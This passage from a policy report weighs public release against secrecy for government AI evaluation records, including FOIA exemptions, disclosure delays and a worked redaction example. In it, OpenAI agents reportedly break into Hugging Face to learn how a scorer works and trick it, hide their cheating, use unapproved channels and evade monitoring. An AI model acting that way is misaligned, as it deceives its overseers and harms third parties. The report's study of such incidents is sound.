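Congress enacted 10 U.S.C. § 130e less than ten months after the ruling. The law dates from December 31, 2011, according to Justia's *Treatment under Freedom of Information Act of critical infrastructure security information* (2013). It lets the Defense Department withhold unclassified information that would reveal vulnerabilities in its critical infrastructure, if exploiting them would probably cause significant damage or disruption. It specifically mentions the safety of explosives, so it would probably cover the maps Milner wanted.

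The U.S. Code's *Treatment under Freedom of Information Act of certain critical infrastructure security information* lets the department withhold information only if it falls into the right category and the department determines in writing that the public interest in disclosure does not outweigh the interest in secrecy. The department must also make its reasons available to anyone who asks, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §130e*.

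This is a rare example of a public interest test in US freedom-of-information law. It favours secrecy more than the British version does, because the Defense Department may withhold the information when the public interests in disclosure and secrecy are equal. Congress also left the weighing of those interests to the department that wants to withhold the information, and a judge might be reluctant to redo it.

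The department can also apply § 130e to a whole category of information at once. The Department of Defense's *Statement of the Basis for the Determination by the Chief Management Officer* (2018) applies it to information about the architecture, design and engineering of the department's computer network. *Milner v. Department of Defense*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, reports that the department cited § 130e when Milner asked about a new wharf for handling explosives, and that the committee wrote to the court in his support.

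Most AI evaluations fall outside § 130e because they describe a model rather than a weakness in military infrastructure. The Freedom of the Press Foundation has posted a Defense Department proposal for a broader law that would keep the public interest test but cover the department's national security information if officials had marked it "controlled unclassified information". If Congress adopted the proposal, the department might be able to withhold its copy of an unclassified AI test report, though the law would probably not protect CAISI's copy.

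Congress could also write a law of this kind for AI testing. Officials could then argue openly that a finding is dangerous, but they would have to consider who needs it and explain their decision. Requesters would have stronger grounds to challenge a refusal than under the 1959 law on the National Security Agency or California's exemption for incident reports, neither of which requires officials to weigh the danger against the need for the information.

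### How a model differs from a chemical plant

A chemical plant stays in one place, so EPA can tell people whether an accident might reach their address, or offer information to those within six miles. But a patient whose hospital suffers an attack aided by a frontier model may live thousands of miles from the developer and the attacker, so officials could not choose whom to inform by address. They could choose by occupation instead, for example by warning hospitals and water companies first.

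The 1999 law also requires the government to give qualified researchers access to the scenarios. This requirement would be easier to adapt to AI. A similar rule could let approved researchers study full transcripts under supervision and publish their conclusions.

Attackers would also use a plant's worst-case scenario to choose a target, but a model's evaluation to choose a tool. Someone who already has access to a model can learn much of the same information by trying it, whereas nobody can safely rehearse an attack on a chemical plant. A public model's score should therefore give an attacker less new information than a plant's casualty estimate. Working attack code, however, could be more useful to a criminal than anything in the plants' files.

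Delayed publication could work much better for AI evaluations than for chemical plants, because many of CAISI's findings will become less dangerous as developers repair faults and replace models. CAISI reported on GLM-5.2 in July 2026 and on GLM-5.3 only two months later. A plant may store the same chemical for decades, so a scenario filed in 2000 could still help an attacker today. Delay would help less with an open model, because nobody can withdraw the copies already downloaded.

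Delay also makes the information less useful. The explosives were still on Indian Island when Milner's case ended, but a company that obtained an AI model's evaluation after eight years in court would be learning about a model that almost nobody still used.

### Who could act on an evaluation?

People who lived near a plant could plan an escape route or press the owner to store less of a chemical. Some commenters on the 2000 rule said that many companies had cut their stocks of dangerous chemicals to avoid the program.

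An ordinary user of an AI model has fewer options, but several kinds of organisation could use an evaluation:

- A hospital or bank could choose a model with better safeguards, or limit what the model can do on its network.
- A security team could bring forward repairs if it learned that attacks had become cheaper.
- An insurer could charge more to cover a company that relied on a weak system.
- Legislators could check whether a model had passed a threshold without any response from the government.

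The public would mostly depend on journalists and campaigners to turn test results into an understandable comparison, as Scorecard did with emissions. This should be easier for AI, because there are only a few frontier developers and most are already well known.

Publicity seems to have changed how factories behave, but it might not change AI developers' behaviour in the same way. Factories don't advertise their emissions, whereas a high score for finding software flaws can help to sell a model. The share of malicious requests that a model complies with is more like an emissions figure, because a high share embarrasses the developer, who can reduce it. CAISI published figures of this kind for GLM-5.2, but its separate public reports on American models appear to have covered safeguards only once.

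## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The documents in these disputes range from seven pages of White House rules to blast maps of a naval base. Officials mostly cited security and the confidentiality of company information as reasons for withholding them. How good those reasons are depends more on the kind of record than on the country.

The table compares the eight kinds of record that an evaluation produces. It applies to a closed model that is already on general sale and was tested by CAISI, AISI or the EU's AI Office, with no Commission investigation open. No court is known to have ruled on a request for an AI evaluation, so the last three columns are predictions based on other cases.

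| Record | What an attacker could gain | What the public could check | US | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions and tools | Hazardous hints, in some cases | Whether the test was fair and hard enough | Uncertain unless classified | Probably refused while in use | Dangerous ones refused, others uncertain |
| Transcripts | A great deal, if they contain working attacks | Whether testers graded fairly | Partial release at best | Partial release at best | Partial release at best |
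| Scores | Little beyond which model to choose | The developer's claims | Probably released, unless a research agreement protects them | Probably released | Perhaps released after a challenge |
| Descriptions of weaknesses | A great deal until repair | Whether the developer repaired them | Refused if classified or confidential | Probably refused until repair | Probably refused until repair |
| Thresholds | Little | Whether officials acted on a warning | Probably released if final and unclassified | Probably released | Mostly what developers have published |
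| Agreements with developers | Almost nothing | Whether a company can edit or delay findings | Probably released in large part | Probably released in large part | Few may exist, since the AI Office can demand access |
| Procedures | Little, apart from security arrangements | Whether officials treat companies alike | In dispute in Protect Democracy's lawsuit | Probably released in large part | Probably released in large part |
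| Correspondence | Little, unless it describes a weakness | Whether anyone softened a conclusion | Partial release | Partial release | Partial release, after delays |

If the NSA holds the only copy, the likely US answer is a refusal in every row.

The 60 pages that ONCD has refused to release belong mostly in the rows for less dangerous material, since they consist of rules, a draft order and correspondence.

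A ruling from April 2026 may still help ONCD. The law firm Husch Blackwell had asked the Commerce Department for final proposals to add foreign companies to an export-restrictions list. According to FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026), a judge in Washington upheld the department's use of Exemption 1 because it had identified specific harms, such as revealing the targets of foreign intelligence and the priorities of export controls. ONCD could argue that releasing its framework would similarly reveal which abilities worry the government. But the Commerce Department won only on a renewed motion, after further briefing, and ONCD has so far given little more than a letter and an index.

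US law ties secrecy to danger less closely than British or EU law does. British and EU officials can withhold a test question because it is dangerous. Since *Milner*, a CAISI official has needed a different ground, while the NSA may withhold even harmless facts about its activities. A US requester's chances therefore depend heavily on which agency ran the test. In Britain and the EU, they depend more on who has to make the case about the public interest. This is usually the department in Britain and the applicant in the EU, so the same score might be easier to get from the British government than from the EU.

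### Have published results helped attackers?

No published study appears to have measured whether a capability score helped anyone carry out an attack. Such a study would be difficult because attackers rarely explain why they chose a model, and scores often appear at about the same time as the model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that methods for drawing out more dangerous abilities could be sensitive to share. The warning is reasonable, but it is not backed by data and concerns methods more than scores.

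The evidence on software flaws is better. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of large American firms early access to Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own and open-source software. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared thirteen of these firms with Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude, and with 26 other large companies. The thirteen more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed relative to the Chinese firms. If disclosure gives attackers useful information, we might expect attacks on those flaws to have risen as well.

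Attackers apparently did not exploit the newly disclosed flaws, even though these had looked as dangerous as earlier ones on a standard prediction score. The share of the firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4%, relative to the Chinese firms. The number they exploited within three months stayed at about 6.5 a month.

Mosk treats the fall as suggestive because so few firms had access. The counts rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change. Public attack code for the firms' flaws increased by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures. Companies also usually publish a flaw together with its fix, so the result only weakly supports publishing an unfixed weakness in a model.

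Other studies are more worrying. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) cites 2012 research on 18 flaws that attackers were already using in secret, which found that the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000 after disclosure. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reports that the median time between a flaw's disclosure and its first exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025 and 2026. That median covers only flaws that somebody eventually exploited, now under 1% of the total.

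These results are compatible. Disclosure seems to make little difference to most flaws and an enormous difference to a few, and Mosk's prediction scores suggest that those few are hard to identify in advance. An agency therefore has good reason to be careful with any unrepaired weakness, but much less reason to be as careful with a general score.

### What delayed disclosure achieves

Researchers who find a software flaw commonly give the company 90 days to repair it before publishing the details. Since 2021, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, has allowed 30 more days for users to install the repair. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, writes that AI has made this timetable clearly insufficient. Attackers are now more likely to find the same flaw independently, and they can work out its details from the repair almost immediately. The extra 30 days may therefore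 give users a false sense of secrecy.

Google's Project Zero will shorten its 90-day disclosure deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028, according to Arghire's *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (2026). In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), Anthropic announced a faster change, from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others.

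Delay is most useful when it produces a repair. *X.js* (2026) examined security advisories for Node.js, which runs programs written in JavaScript. Up to 2018, 70% of advisories had no recorded repair, but by 2026 only 6% lacked one. Advisories now typically follow repairs by days, whereas the median gap up to 2018 was 162 days. This pattern is consistent with better coordination between researchers and developers, but does not prove that deadlines caused the change. The wider evidence is thin, as Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found a dated repair for only 15.7% of the 3,758 exploited flaws they examined.

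Governments could set similar deadlines for weaknesses in AI models, though a safeguard can be harder to repair than ordinary software. A developer may block one way around a model's refusal but leave a close variant open. When a deadline expires, officials should therefore reassess the danger before publishing the weakness.

### What happens when developers can see the test

A developer that has the questions can train a model on them, deliberately or by collecting web pages that contain them. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) looked for signs of this in SWE-Bench, a public test in which models repair faults in real software. The researchers gave models only the description of a fault, without the code, and asked which file contained it. Models named the right file in up to 76% of cases from the test, but in no more than 53% of cases from software outside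 it. Memory of the test probably explains part of the gap, though the models may also be more familiar with the software in SWE-Bench for other reasons.

Publishing the scoring rules can also affect how models behave. During the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test that its designers had described in a public paper. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents had read the paper and wrongly concluded that the automatic scorer would fail them if they had obviously cheated. They then put most of their effort into hiding the cheating.

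These findings support keeping test questions private while testers still use them. They don't justify withholding the scores, because publishing a score doesn't give developers any questions to train a model on. Researchers know much less about how far training on public questions inflates safety scores in particular. A developer could train a model to refuse the exact requests in a public test, which would make the model look safer than it was.

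### What publication has corrected

Open records allowed Bonhomme and Dulaunoy to find a large mistake in their own field. They traced every exploitation date to its source and found that one data collector had been logging the publication of attack code as an actual attack. The error affected 40% of the exploitation dates in their first measurement. Someone who had received only the final averages could not have noticed it.

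The Hugging Face incident is a more direct example. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, 2026. OpenAI found on July 20 that its own agents were responsible. It said so the next day and promised a technical report within weeks (OpenAI, 2026). That report and the 91-page analysis by METR and Redwood Research came out just under six weeks after the first disclosure, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

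The two documents changed the public account. Until then, people had believed that only one or two agents attacked Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI also disclosed that its monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test.

METR and Redwood also found that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. Press reports had said that the agents broke in to steal the answers, but the agents could already produce answers. A company that relied on those reports might have locked up the answers without addressing the agents' attempts to trick the scorer.

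The investigation was narrow. Three people worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt, one of the three, writes that nearly all their data came from July 7 to 13, although agents had been using unapproved message boards since May. The agreement with OpenAI also excluded the quality of the company's safeguards from the investigation. The investigators took no payment, and METR stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report said otherwise.

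OpenAI's own report disclosed less. Forlini points out that it left out the instructions researchers had given the agents, and *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticises it for quoting almost none of the models' reasoning. Hugging Face, the victim, had published the most technical account on July 29, with lines of code and evidence from its systems.

The incident also strengthens the argument for publishing the government's rules. Protect Democracy points out in its complaint that evaluators now working on this kind of failure cannot know whether the framework tests for it, or whether their remedies conflict with federal requirements.

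Expert review can also improve tests without full publication. METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) counted 17 recommendations on how OpenAI tested a group of open models. OpenAI adopted eight, including five of the six most urgent. It did not tell METR its risk thresholds, so METR could not check whether they were sensible.

### A worked example: one report in three piles

Suppose that CAISI tests an invented American model and finishes a 40-page report a week before the model goes on sale. A journalist asks for the report on launch day. Leaving the law aside for a moment, a sensible official might divide it like this:

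| Pages | Contents | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Summary and overall scores | Release | Buyers need them, and they describe no method of attack |
| 4–9 | How the tests worked, costs and limits | Release | Readers can judge whether the scores mean much |
| 10–15 | Results by subject | Release, with one combined grade for biology | A detailed breakdown might show where the model is most useful for harm |
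| 16–18 | Comparison with the government's threshold | Release | The public can see whether the result called for action |
| 19–23 | Two unrepaired faults in the safeguards | Delay | The description would let others repeat them |
| 24–26 | The developer's comments on the draft | Release, without plans for future products | Readers can see whether the company changed the findings |
| 27–34 | Transcripts | Release three pages, withhold five | The five contain working attack code |
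| 35–38 | Private test questions | Withhold while the test is in use | Developers could train on them |
| 39–40 | Staff advice to senior officials | Withhold | Staff may need privacy to give blunt advice |

The journalist would get 24 pages, with small deletions, on launch day and five more later. The 11 withheld pages would matter to a specialist who wanted to repeat the tests, but most readers could judge the main findings without them. AISI's December report on two OpenAI models came out in a broadly similar form.

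The combined grade for biology follows a real precedent. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a test of how well safeguards resist attack, gives each system an overall grade. MLCommons also published pooled results for each kind of attack and hazard, but withheld each system's results at that level of detail. It considered the worst realistic harm from each disclosure, because nobody can take back a published result. Child-safety experts advised that one set of the withheld figures would be valuable to organisations that respond to exploitation, so MLCommons expects to publish that set in future releases.

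The delayed pages need a written explanation. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a five-part form for each restriction, which CAISI could complete for pages 19–23 as follows:

- **Threat:** anyone with an account could use the faults to get past a refusal.
- **Harm:** misuse is plausible, and the damage could be serious.
- **Safer version:** deleting a few words would not help, because the surrounding text gives the method away.
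- **Who may see it:** the developer and the agencies that need to respond.
- **Next review:** when the developer repairs the faults, or after 30 days, whichever comes first.

The same proposal includes a public log of restrictions, so the journalist would know what kind of material was missing and when officials would reconsider. Even a short list of redactions helps. After METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, METR's Lucas Sato listed the redactions, which included details of a checklist and some longer extracts of the model's reasoning. He said none of them had affected the conclusions.

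FOIA would produce a slightly different result. It has no exemption for delaying release, so CAISI would have to find another ground for withholding pages 19–23, perhaps that the developer supplied some of the details in confidence. The journalist might then have to request them again after the repair. Pages 35–38 may have no protection if nobody has classified them, although releasing them would ruin the test. Exemption 5 probably covers pages 39–40.

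British and EU law would come closer. Under the UK Act, repairing a fault changes how the public interest test applies, so a second request could succeed where the first failed. The EU's Regulation 1049/2001 expressly states that its exceptions apply only as long as a document's content justifies protection.

### Can FOIA keep up with AI?

In fiscal year 2025, US agencies received a record 1.7 million FOIA requests, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026). They ended the year with 339,671 requests past the legal deadline, 27% more than a year earlier. Agencies took an average of 49 days to process simple requests and finished about three quarters of complex ones within 100 days. Appeals took another 94 days on average.

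NIST, which would handle a request for a CAISI report, has a small but growing queue. It had 165 overdue requests in late 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Fiscal Year 2024 Quarter 4* (2024). The department's *Fiscal Year 2026 Quarter 3* (2026) lists 275. NIST received 49 requests in that quarter and processed 35. At that rate, it would need nearly two years to clear the overdue requests even if no new ones arrived.

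Staff cuts probably explain part of the delay. The Commerce Department lost 26% of its full-time FOIA staff between the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years while its backlog grew by 40%, according to *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) from OGIS, the federal office that mediates FOIA disputes.

A short request for one named report might move faster, since the Commerce Department's average for simple requests was between 20 and 30 days. But NIST would probably have to consult the developer and perhaps the intelligence agencies, which would make the request complex. A requester who waited 100 days for an answer and 94 for an appeal would wait more than six months before going to court, and the developer might well have released a newer model by then.

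Suing early can help. Protect Democracy received its first records within two weeks of filing suit, and a full list of withheld records twelve weeks after its request. But most requesters cannot afford a federal lawsuit, and Protect Democracy's has still not produced the framework. According to Adam Marshall, who has litigated FOIA requests for journalists, many reporters have given up on the law for anything with a shorter deadline than a book. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, he says agencies trying to work faster could use AI at low risk for simple jobs such as sorting documents and acknowledging requests, but he wants much more caution where AI would make the decisions at the core of FOIA. He also wants agencies to test whether a tool shortens the wait.

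The law is still useful when it is slow. Agencies refused in full only 6% of the requests they reviewed for exemptions in the 2025 fiscal year, though many requests concern people's own files and have little in common with AI testing. A score may be out of date within months, but an agreement that lets a developer edit the government's findings could affect every report for years. FOIA is therefore better suited to agreements and procedures than to scores, which an agency would have to publish at launch for most buyers to benefit.

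### Alternatives to public release

Releasing records to the public is only one way to check the government's work. Other people can examine the same records before the public can, or see parts that should stay secret.

Congressional committees have the widest reach, since they can demand documents, question officials in private, and receive classified material. A committee could compare CAISI's unpublished findings on American models with what the developers told customers. But the majority party decides which questions a committee pursues, and it may not want to embarrass a president from its own party. Members also need to know what to ask for. Protect Democracy argues that Congress cannot meaningfully oversee programs whose terms it has not seen.

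Inspectors general investigate waste and misconduct from within government agencies. The Commerce Department's inspector general has a legal right to CAISI's records and could ask who ordered the June pause and why. Inspectors general usually publish their findings with sensitive passages removed. Their independence is less secure than the law intended. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, and a judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them. The White House offices have no inspector general of their own, so no internal inspector general could examine ONCD's choice of trusted partners.

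A judge can read a disputed record in private, which would suit a document as short as the framework. It would work less well for thousands of pages of transcripts, because few judges could tell whether a piece of code was dangerous. Judges can get expert help, though. In a case about the failed 1980 mission to rescue American hostages in Iran, a district judge appointed an outside expert with a security clearance to help sort a large set of classified documents, and in 1988 the D.C. Circuit declined to stop the arrangement. The main drawback of private review is that somebody has to sue before a judge can do it.

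Cleared outside reviewers would have the technical knowledge that most judges and legislators lack. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains that evaluators who see a company's internal tests can interpret their own results better and verify the company's claims, but that wider access increases the risk of leaks. Participants at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested giving people different levels of detail according to their security clearance or legal role, with broader findings shared more widely. They also wanted legal protection for sharing information, since people might otherwise suppress it for fear of being sued.

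These reviewers need a right to publish something, because otherwise the public's only reassurance is that they exist. Evaluators now embedded in AI companies have that right by contract, but only where a company has invited them. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log incidents of agents misbehaving and submit the most serious to deeper investigation, ideally by independent researchers. Air accident investigators in the United States already have more power, since they can demand evidence from an airline and publish what they find. Congress could give a similar body access to both companies' and agencies' records.

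Fixed dates for later release would be the easiest change. US classification rules already require officials to set a date or event for declassification, but the usual limit is ten years, and some documents stay secret for 25 or more. Those periods are too long for a model that may be obsolete within a year. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) suggests that the institutes would probably have less friction with developers if they waited until a model was on sale before giving test results to their foreign counterparts. The institutes could follow the same timetable for public release, publishing scores on launch day and weaknesses after they are fixed.

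Officials could still extend a date whenever it suited them, so each extension should come with a public reason that outsiders can contest. The best time to set the date is before the tests begin, because CAISI would then have to commit to publishing without knowing whether the results would embarrass the government, an American company or a Chinese one.
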